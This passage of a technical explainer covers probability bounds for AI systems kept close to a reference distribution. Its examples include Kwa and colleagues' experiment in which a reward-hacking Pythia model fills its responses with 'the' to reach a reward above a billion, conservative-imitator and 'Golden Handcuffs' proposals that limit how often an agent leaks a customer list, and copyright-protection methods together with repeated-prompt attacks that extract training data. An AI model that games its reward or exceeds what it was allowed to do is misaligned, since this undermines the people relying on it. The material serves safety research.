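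Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 random token sequences each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly like a bell curve, which has a light tail, though the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They then ran an adversarial search for sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.4 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

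This is good evidence that an ordinary optimiser could not easily reach extreme rewards in these models. But 16,000 samples cannot show how large the reward gets once in a billion responses, and the adversarial search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising against a learned reward eventually lowers true quality. That should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in real reward models depend on the quality of the response.

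Kwa and colleagues had to build the failure in to observe it. They trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the", and adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many instances of "the". By the end, its responses consisted largely of that word, and its reward exceeded a billion. They note that clipping the rewards, which some developers do, would have prevented this.

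### A base policy that never overestimates the human

The chain from human to agent fails because the imitator may give the human's rare actions too much probability. Cohen and colleagues propose a base policy that avoids this by giving each action M, the lowest probability that any model in the conservative imitator's top set assigns to it. As long as the true model of the human is in the set, M is at most the human's probability for every action, and so for every trajectory.

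The rest of the proof takes one line. Since M(x) ≤ P(x), ln(G(x)/M(x)) is at least ln(G(x)/P(x)) for every trajectory x, and averaging over what the agent does gives

KL(G‖P) ≤ KL(G‖M).

An agent within b nats of M is therefore within b nats of the human. Theorem 1's construction no longer works, because a strange program can add probability to an average but not to a minimum. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

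The guarantee relative to the human is still only the logarithmic bound. The table compares an ordinary imitator at a forward KL of 0.01 with the pessimistic base policy, assuming the human leaks once in a billion conversations.

| Agent's budget per conversation | Limit on leaks, ordinary imitator | Limit on leaks, pessimistic base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 2.7% | 0.079% |
| 1 nat | 36% | 5.9% |
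| 10 nats | 100% | 52% |
| 20 nats | 100% | 97% |

At the budgets of the Mixtral experiment, the agent could therefore leak in more than half of its conversations even if the base policy never overestimates the human. Only events that the human never causes stay impossible. The true model can also still drop out of the top set, with probability at most α/w.

The inequality M ≤ P also gives bounds under measures stricter than reverse KL. If no trajectory is more than 100 times as likely under the agent as under M, then none is more than 100 times as likely under the agent as under the human, and the probability of a leak is again at most one in ten million. Cohen and colleagues do not discuss this combination, but it would give a stronger guarantee with their base policy than a KL budget does.

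Where the models disagree, M adds up to less than 1, so an agent that always acts must be some distance from M, even if it pursues no reward. If the minima add up to 99% at each of 1,000 steps, they add up to e^(−10.05) over the conversation, and an agent that completes every conversation alone is at least 10.05 nats from M. The simulated travel agent's next decision, where the minima added up to 37%, would add about one nat by itself. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, ideally by asking a human.

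Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because there is no practical way to compute the minimum over all plausible models. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using a group of separately trained models instead where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

Readers on LessWrong also objected that staying close to a human rules out doing what no human could. One would happily reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps that no person would think of, and argued that we can judge results in unfamiliar situations better than we can judge behaviour. Another doubted that rewards extend to new situations any more reliably than a sense of normal behaviour does. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They expect their method to allow performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic,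 and they don't propose a way to exceed that.

A later proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), puts the caution into the agent's beliefs about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the Bayesian agent also considers it possible to receive a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards, it avoids novel schemes because it has much to lose and little to gain from them. It can hand control to a safe mentor. The paper's guarantee concerns simple unprecedented events, the kind that the agent in Theorem 1 waits for.

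## Language models kept close to a copyright-safe model

A language model trained on novels sometimes reproduces long stretches of them word for word. A model trained without those novels could do so only by accident. Some developers therefore use the bounds from the earlier sections to keep a capable model close to one that never saw the protected work. They can compute both models' probabilities exactly, which nobody can do for a human.

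Here P is the distribution of responses to a given prompt from a reference model that never saw the work, rather than from a human. Q is the distribution for the system that people use, and A is the event that a response reproduces a protected passage. The probability p is much smaller than the one in a billion for the sales representative. If the passage is 200 tokens long, about 800 characters, and the reference model gives each correct next token a probability of about 5% (a log loss of about 3 nats), then p is about e^(−600), or 10⁻²⁶¹. The 5% is illustrative, and a more predictable passage would have a larger p.

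### Near access-freeness

Under US law, a copyright holder alleging copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. If two poets independently write the same poem, neither has infringed. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) bases a definition on this rule. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its response distribution diverges by at most k bits from that of a safe model trained without that work. The divergence is either max-divergence or reverse KL, and one bit corresponds to a factor of two in likelihood ratio.

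For max-divergence, the event bound is the multiplicative bound with base 2:

q ≤ 2^k p.

Because p is so small, k can be large. A k of 100 bits multiplies the probability of the example passage by about 10³⁰, which still leaves it at roughly 10⁻²³⁰.

For reverse KL, Vyas and colleagues need an extra assumption. The log-likelihood ratio L has to stay within a factor of 1 ± ε of its own mean, except with probability δ. Then

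q ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) p + δ,

which is the truncation inequality with λ set a little above the mean. The extra assumption does most of the work. Consider a system that copies the passage in one response out of three and otherwise answers exactly as the reference does. Its L is 599 nats when it copies and −0.4 nats when it doesn't, so the mean is 199 nats, or 288 bits. The system is near access-free in KL at k = 288, but its L is never close to its mean, and no choice of ε gives a bound below one third.

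A user can also paste in a passage and ask for it back. Any model will then repeat it, so p is close to 1 and the definition permits the copy. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, because a word processor also reproduces protected text that someone pastes into it.

### Two models trained on separate data

Vyas and colleagues build such a model by splitting the training data in two, so that no protected work appears in both halves, and training one model on each half. For any protected work, at least one of the two models was trained without it and serves as the safe model. The combined model gives each response the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1. The conservative imitator also takes a minimum over models, but it queries a human for help instead of rescaling.

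Before rescaling, the minima add up to 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models. Since the minimum is never more than the safe model's probability,

q ≤ p/(1 − TV).

A small total variation distance between the two models therefore gives a multiplicative bound on the combined model, whereas an ordinary imitator's small distance from its target gives only an additive one. Suppose the two models differ by 0.01 because each recites text from its own half of the training data in 1% of responses. The combined model is within 0.01 of both, but it recites a protected text at most 1.01 times as often as the model that never saw it. Taking the minimum of the two probabilities removes whatever only one model has learned. Even if each model recited in 50% of its responses, the factor would be only 2.

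The guarantee depends on the split keeping each copyrighted work in only one half of the training data. If a novel's opening line also appears on hundreds of websites, both halves contain it and neither model is safe for that line. For works that appear in up to m documents, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 parts.

Rescaling a distribution over whole images or long texts is impractical, so they also propose a version that rejects samples. The program draws a response from any model, including one trained on all the data. It accepts the response if its probability is at most 2^k times what each safe model gives it, and otherwise draws again. If the program accepts a fraction ν of draws, then

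q ≤ (2^k/ν) p.

They tested this version on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They added copies of two other images, which made up about 2% of the training set, and put the copies of one image in each half. A model trained on the whole set reproduced both images. With k = 500 bits, the program rejected the copies, which were 3.5% of the images it drew. None of 2,000 images from the protected model resembled either added image, which suggests that copies make up less than about 0.15% of its output.

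The formal guarantee is that q produces any given image with at most 2⁵⁰¹ times the probability that a safe model does. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce a particular image of this kind with probability 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the probability of an exact copy stays below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. But a copy doesn't have to be exact. If each of the 3,072 colour values may differ by up to two steps out of 256 in either direction, there are about 2⁷¹³³ versions of the image. If the safe model is as likely to produce each of them as the original, the limit on q rises to 2⁻⁴⁶. With three steps, a difference hardly anyone would notice, the limit is above 1.

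The text experiments used pairs of small language models trained on separate parts of a web dataset, and combined each pair token by token. The combined models predicted text slightly better than either original. For the larger pair, the average k was 0.23 bits per token. This adds up to 46 bits over 200 tokens, compared with the example passage's surprisal of 866 bits (600 nats).

That average comes from random stretches of training text, but the two models disagree most where one of them has memorised something. Suppose one model assigns the next token of a memorised passage a probability of 99% and the other assigns it 5%. The minimum is 5% for that token, and the minimums for all other tokens add up to at most 1%. After rescaling, the combined model gives the memorised token at least 83%. It reproduces ten such tokens in a row at least 16% of the time, but all 200 with a probability of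 only about 10⁻¹⁶. The k for each token is about 4 bits, nearly 18 times the average.

### Declining to answer

Rescaling and repeated drawing both produce an answer even when the safe models have almost nothing in common. A program could instead stop after R draws and decline to answer. In a smoother variant of the rejection method by Vyas and colleagues, the program accepts a drawn response with probability 2^k × m/d, capped at 1, where d is the probability of the response under the model that produced it and m is the lowest probability that any safe model gives it. One draw therefore produces a particular response with probability at most 2^k m, and R draws do so with probability at most R times that. For every model in the set, then,

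q ≤ R × 2^k × p,

where p is that model's probability of the event.

The bound no longer includes the fraction ν, and it is relative to the safest model in the set, even if nobody knows which one that is. Suppose a company has three imitators of its sales representative. Two leak the customer list in 1% of conversations, and the third leaks it in one in a billion. With k = 0 and R = 10, the program leaks the list in at most one in 100 million conversations.

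The method leaves some requests unanswered. If the program accepts 30% of draws, it declines 2.8% of requests after ten draws. The problem is worse for long responses, because models that overlap by 90% on every token have a guaranteed overlap of only 0.9²⁰⁰, or one in 1.4 billion, on a 200-token response. Like the conservative imitator, the method doesn't protect against a mistake that all the models have learned.

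### Anchored Decoding

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies a KL budget to full-size language models. It pairs a large "risky" model trained on mixed sources with a smaller safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method samples from a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. The weights are chosen to keep the result as close as possible to the risky model while its KL divergence from the safe model stays within the token's budget.

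The user sets an allowance of k nats per token. For responses of up to 200 tokens, the budget K for the whole response is 200 times k, and by the chain rule the KL divergence over the whole response is at most K. Unused allowance carries over to later tokens, which helps because the two models agree on most tokens and differ sharply on a few. He et al. tried values of k from 0.1 to 20.

They also reduce the initial budget when the risky model seems to have memorized the prompt. For each prompt token, they compute the log of the ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's, and they subtract the average of the five largest values from the budget. This forces the system to follow the safe model at the start of the response, where most copying began in their measurements.

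The experiments paired two safe models, TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B, with three risky ones, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout, making six pairs. In five of the pairs, the two models divide text into tokens differently, so the program works one byte at a time.

He and colleagues measured copying by prompting each system with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and comparing the continuations with the originals on six measures of overlap, such as the longest shared run of words. They scored each system by how much of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models it closed. At a score of 75% or more, Anchored Decoding kept more of the risky model's quality than any competing method on all six pairs. With TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, web searches supported 53% of the claims in Anchored Decoding's biographies, compared with 44% for the best competitor and 9% for the safe model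 alone. Anchored Decoding with this pair took about 1.1 times as long per token as the risky model alone.

He and colleagues also tested a version with max-divergence instead of KL. It caps each token's probability at e^(k_t) times the safe model's, where k_t is the allowance available at that token, and keeps the uncapped tokens' probabilities proportional to the risky model's. For the same reduction in copying, this version wrote more fluently but got fewer facts right. He and colleagues keep KL as the default because they consider a worst-case limit too strict for copyright, which depends on the overall similarity of two works. Another variant followed the risky model until it had used up the whole budget K, then switched to the safe model. It did worse than the standard method, even though both satisfy the same limit on KL over the response.

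### What the budgets allow for a long passage

The table gives the largest probability of reproducing the 200-token example passage, which the safe model produces with probability 10⁻²⁶¹. The third column relies only on the KL divergence over the whole response being at most K. The fourth also relies on how Anchored Decoding uses its budget, as explained below. The last column is for the max-divergence version.

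| Nats per token, k | Nats per response, K | KL over the response | KL spent along every response | Max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 3.4% | 10⁻¹⁵³ | 10⁻²⁵² |
| 0.5 | 100 | 17% | 10⁻⁸⁵ | 10⁻²¹⁷ |
| 1 | 200 | 33% | 10⁻⁵¹ | 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |
| 2 | 400 | 67% | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 3 or more | 600 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The KL guarantee alone is very weak. It limits the probability of copying the passage to roughly K divided by the 600 nats it takes to make the passage certain. Both numbers grow in proportion to length, so a passage ten times as long would have nearly the same limit. At k = 1, a system can copy the whole passage in one response out of three and still satisfy the guarantee.

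Anchored Decoding can't behave like that system. He and colleagues prove that the total KL along every response, not only the average over responses, stays within the budget. To reproduce the passage, Anchored Decoding must use some of that budget on each token. Making a token certain takes 3 nats if the safe model gives it a probability of 5%, so with 1 nat per token, Anchored Decoding can raise that probability to at most 55%. The probability of producing 200 such tokens in a row is then at most about 10⁻⁵¹. He and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows from their proof and the two-outcome inequality.

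These figures assume that every token is equally hard to guess. If half the tokens were completely predictable and each of the others contributed 6 nats, the limit at k = 1 would rise from 10⁻⁵¹ to 10⁻³⁵. At the extreme, if a single token contributed all 600 nats, it would go back up to 33%. The max-divergence limit would not change, because it depends only on the total.

Near-copies matter less for text than they did for images. Suppose any 20 of the 200 tokens may differ, and that a changed token doesn't affect how well the safe model predicts the rest. The safe model's probability of producing a near-copy then rises to at most 10⁻²⁰⁷, and the max-divergence bound at k = 1 limits the probability for the model kept close to it to 10⁻¹²⁰.

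Both the KL and the max-divergence versions allow a system to copy short passages. At k = 1, it can follow the safe model for 134 tokens, save its allowance and then copy 66 tokens, about 260 characters of a novel, with certainty in every response. Limits on the whole response therefore start to restrict copying only for passages longer than about K/3 tokens.

This makes the limits hard to compare with the copying that He and colleagues measured. Their overlap measures include runs of a few words, on which the guarantee sets no limit under most budgets. Their score is also the share of a gap that a method closes, not how often copying occurs. Closing 75% of the gap leaves a quarter of the excess copying, whereas at k = 1 the bounds keep the rate of exact 200-token copies too low for any test to detect.

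The reduction they measured comes from how the two models differ on memorised text, which the guarantee doesn't describe. When the risky model is reproducing a memorised novel, it gives nearly all its probability to tokens that the safe model gives little, so the divergence jumps and uses up the budget. He and colleagues checked this with 180 prompts each for novels, biographies and recent amateur stories, and the largest divergences were more common for the novels. At k = 3, however, the budget rarely had any effect in the examples they plotted, and the output was almost the same as the risky model's.

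The same mechanism suppresses some legitimate text. The safe model assigns low probability to rare facts that only the large model has learned, just as it does to memorised prose. He et al. found that biographies of both obscure and famous people became more accurate as the budget increased.

### Copying that near access-freeness permits

Near access-freeness limits each response to each prompt by comparison with a safe model. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2026; not the Cohen of the imitation-learning papers) argues that this isn't enough to protect an honest user from copying by accident. He proves that near access-free models can enable verbatim copying in two ways.

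The first concerns the combined model that Vyas and colleagues build from two models, each trained on half of the data. Suppose the training program also stores each work in a lookup table, under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. When a user's prompt matches the description, the model whose half contains the work returns it with certainty. The other model gives the text a tiny but positive probability. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each response and rescales the results to sum to one. Every other response gets zero, so the combined model also returns the protected text with certainty.

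The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, because its k depends on the prompt. For the example passage, k would be 866 bits on that prompt, so the bound on q would be 1. A system with the same budget for every prompt, such as Anchored Decoding, avoids this failure for long passages. The rejection method with a fixed k also rejects the text, but it may then keep drawing forever, as Aloni Cohen notes. A program with a limit on draws would stop without answering.

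His second theorem holds even when k is the same for every prompt and arbitrarily small. It describes models that are k-near access-free relative to a safe model that outputs random bits, yet from which a user with no knowledge of the training data can recover all of it with probability above 99%. The number of prompts needed grows polynomially with the size of the data and with 1/k.

For example, suppose each prompt asks for one bit of the training data. With k = 0.1 bits, the model can answer correctly 53.6% of the time (2^0.1 times one half). If the user asks for the same bit about 5,600 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of getting that bit wrong is below one in a million. At 8 bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters takes about 90 million prompts. No single answer resembles the page, and each stays within the limit, but the budgets of the separate answers add up,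 as they do over a million conversations with the sales agent.

Anchored Decoding has the same gap because its budget resets with each response. A user who pastes the end of one response into the next prompt gets another K nats. The reduction for suspicious prompts removes only part of that new budget. For example, if the five largest log-likelihood ratios average 10 nats, a budget of 200 nats falls to 190.

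Both of Aloni Cohen's constructions are models deliberately built to store text in a lookup table, which ordinary training doesn't create. He agrees that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings. His theorems show that the definition is not sufficient by itself, but Vyas and colleagues had not claimed that it rules out infringement in all settings. He discusses an earlier attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who used repeated prompts to make protected image models reproduce chosen works. Their version of the rejection method differs from the original, so he considers the result good but not conclusive evidence that the original can fail.

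He proposes a guarantee that covers everything a user does with a model. In engineering, a clean room is a procedure in which a team builds a product from a description of what it should do, without seeing the competitor's version. By analogy, he considers how likely a user would be to copy a given work with a model trained without it. If this probability is at most β for every work, the user counts as blameless at level β. He then shows that a blameless user of the real model copies some protected work with probability at most

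(e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ,

where N is the number of protected works represented in the training data. The training has to satisfy the relaxed form of differential privacy with parameters ε and δ, and no protected expression may appear in more than one training item.

This guarantee covers any number of prompts because differential privacy limits how much the model itself depends on one item, and that limit also applies to anything a user does with the model. The drawback is the factor N. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the multiplier on β is about 30 million. Aloni Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of around 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. Nobody, including the user, can check β. At 10⁻⁹ the limit is 3%, and at 10⁻⁶ the formula gives no limit. Cohen considers the factor N unnecessarily pessimistic, since a photograph of a bird is not at risk of resembling most books, but removing it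 would take further assumptions about which works can resemble each other. He thinks that datasets of tens of thousands of items, which might be enough to fine-tune a model but not to train one from scratch, could meet the condition on duplicates.
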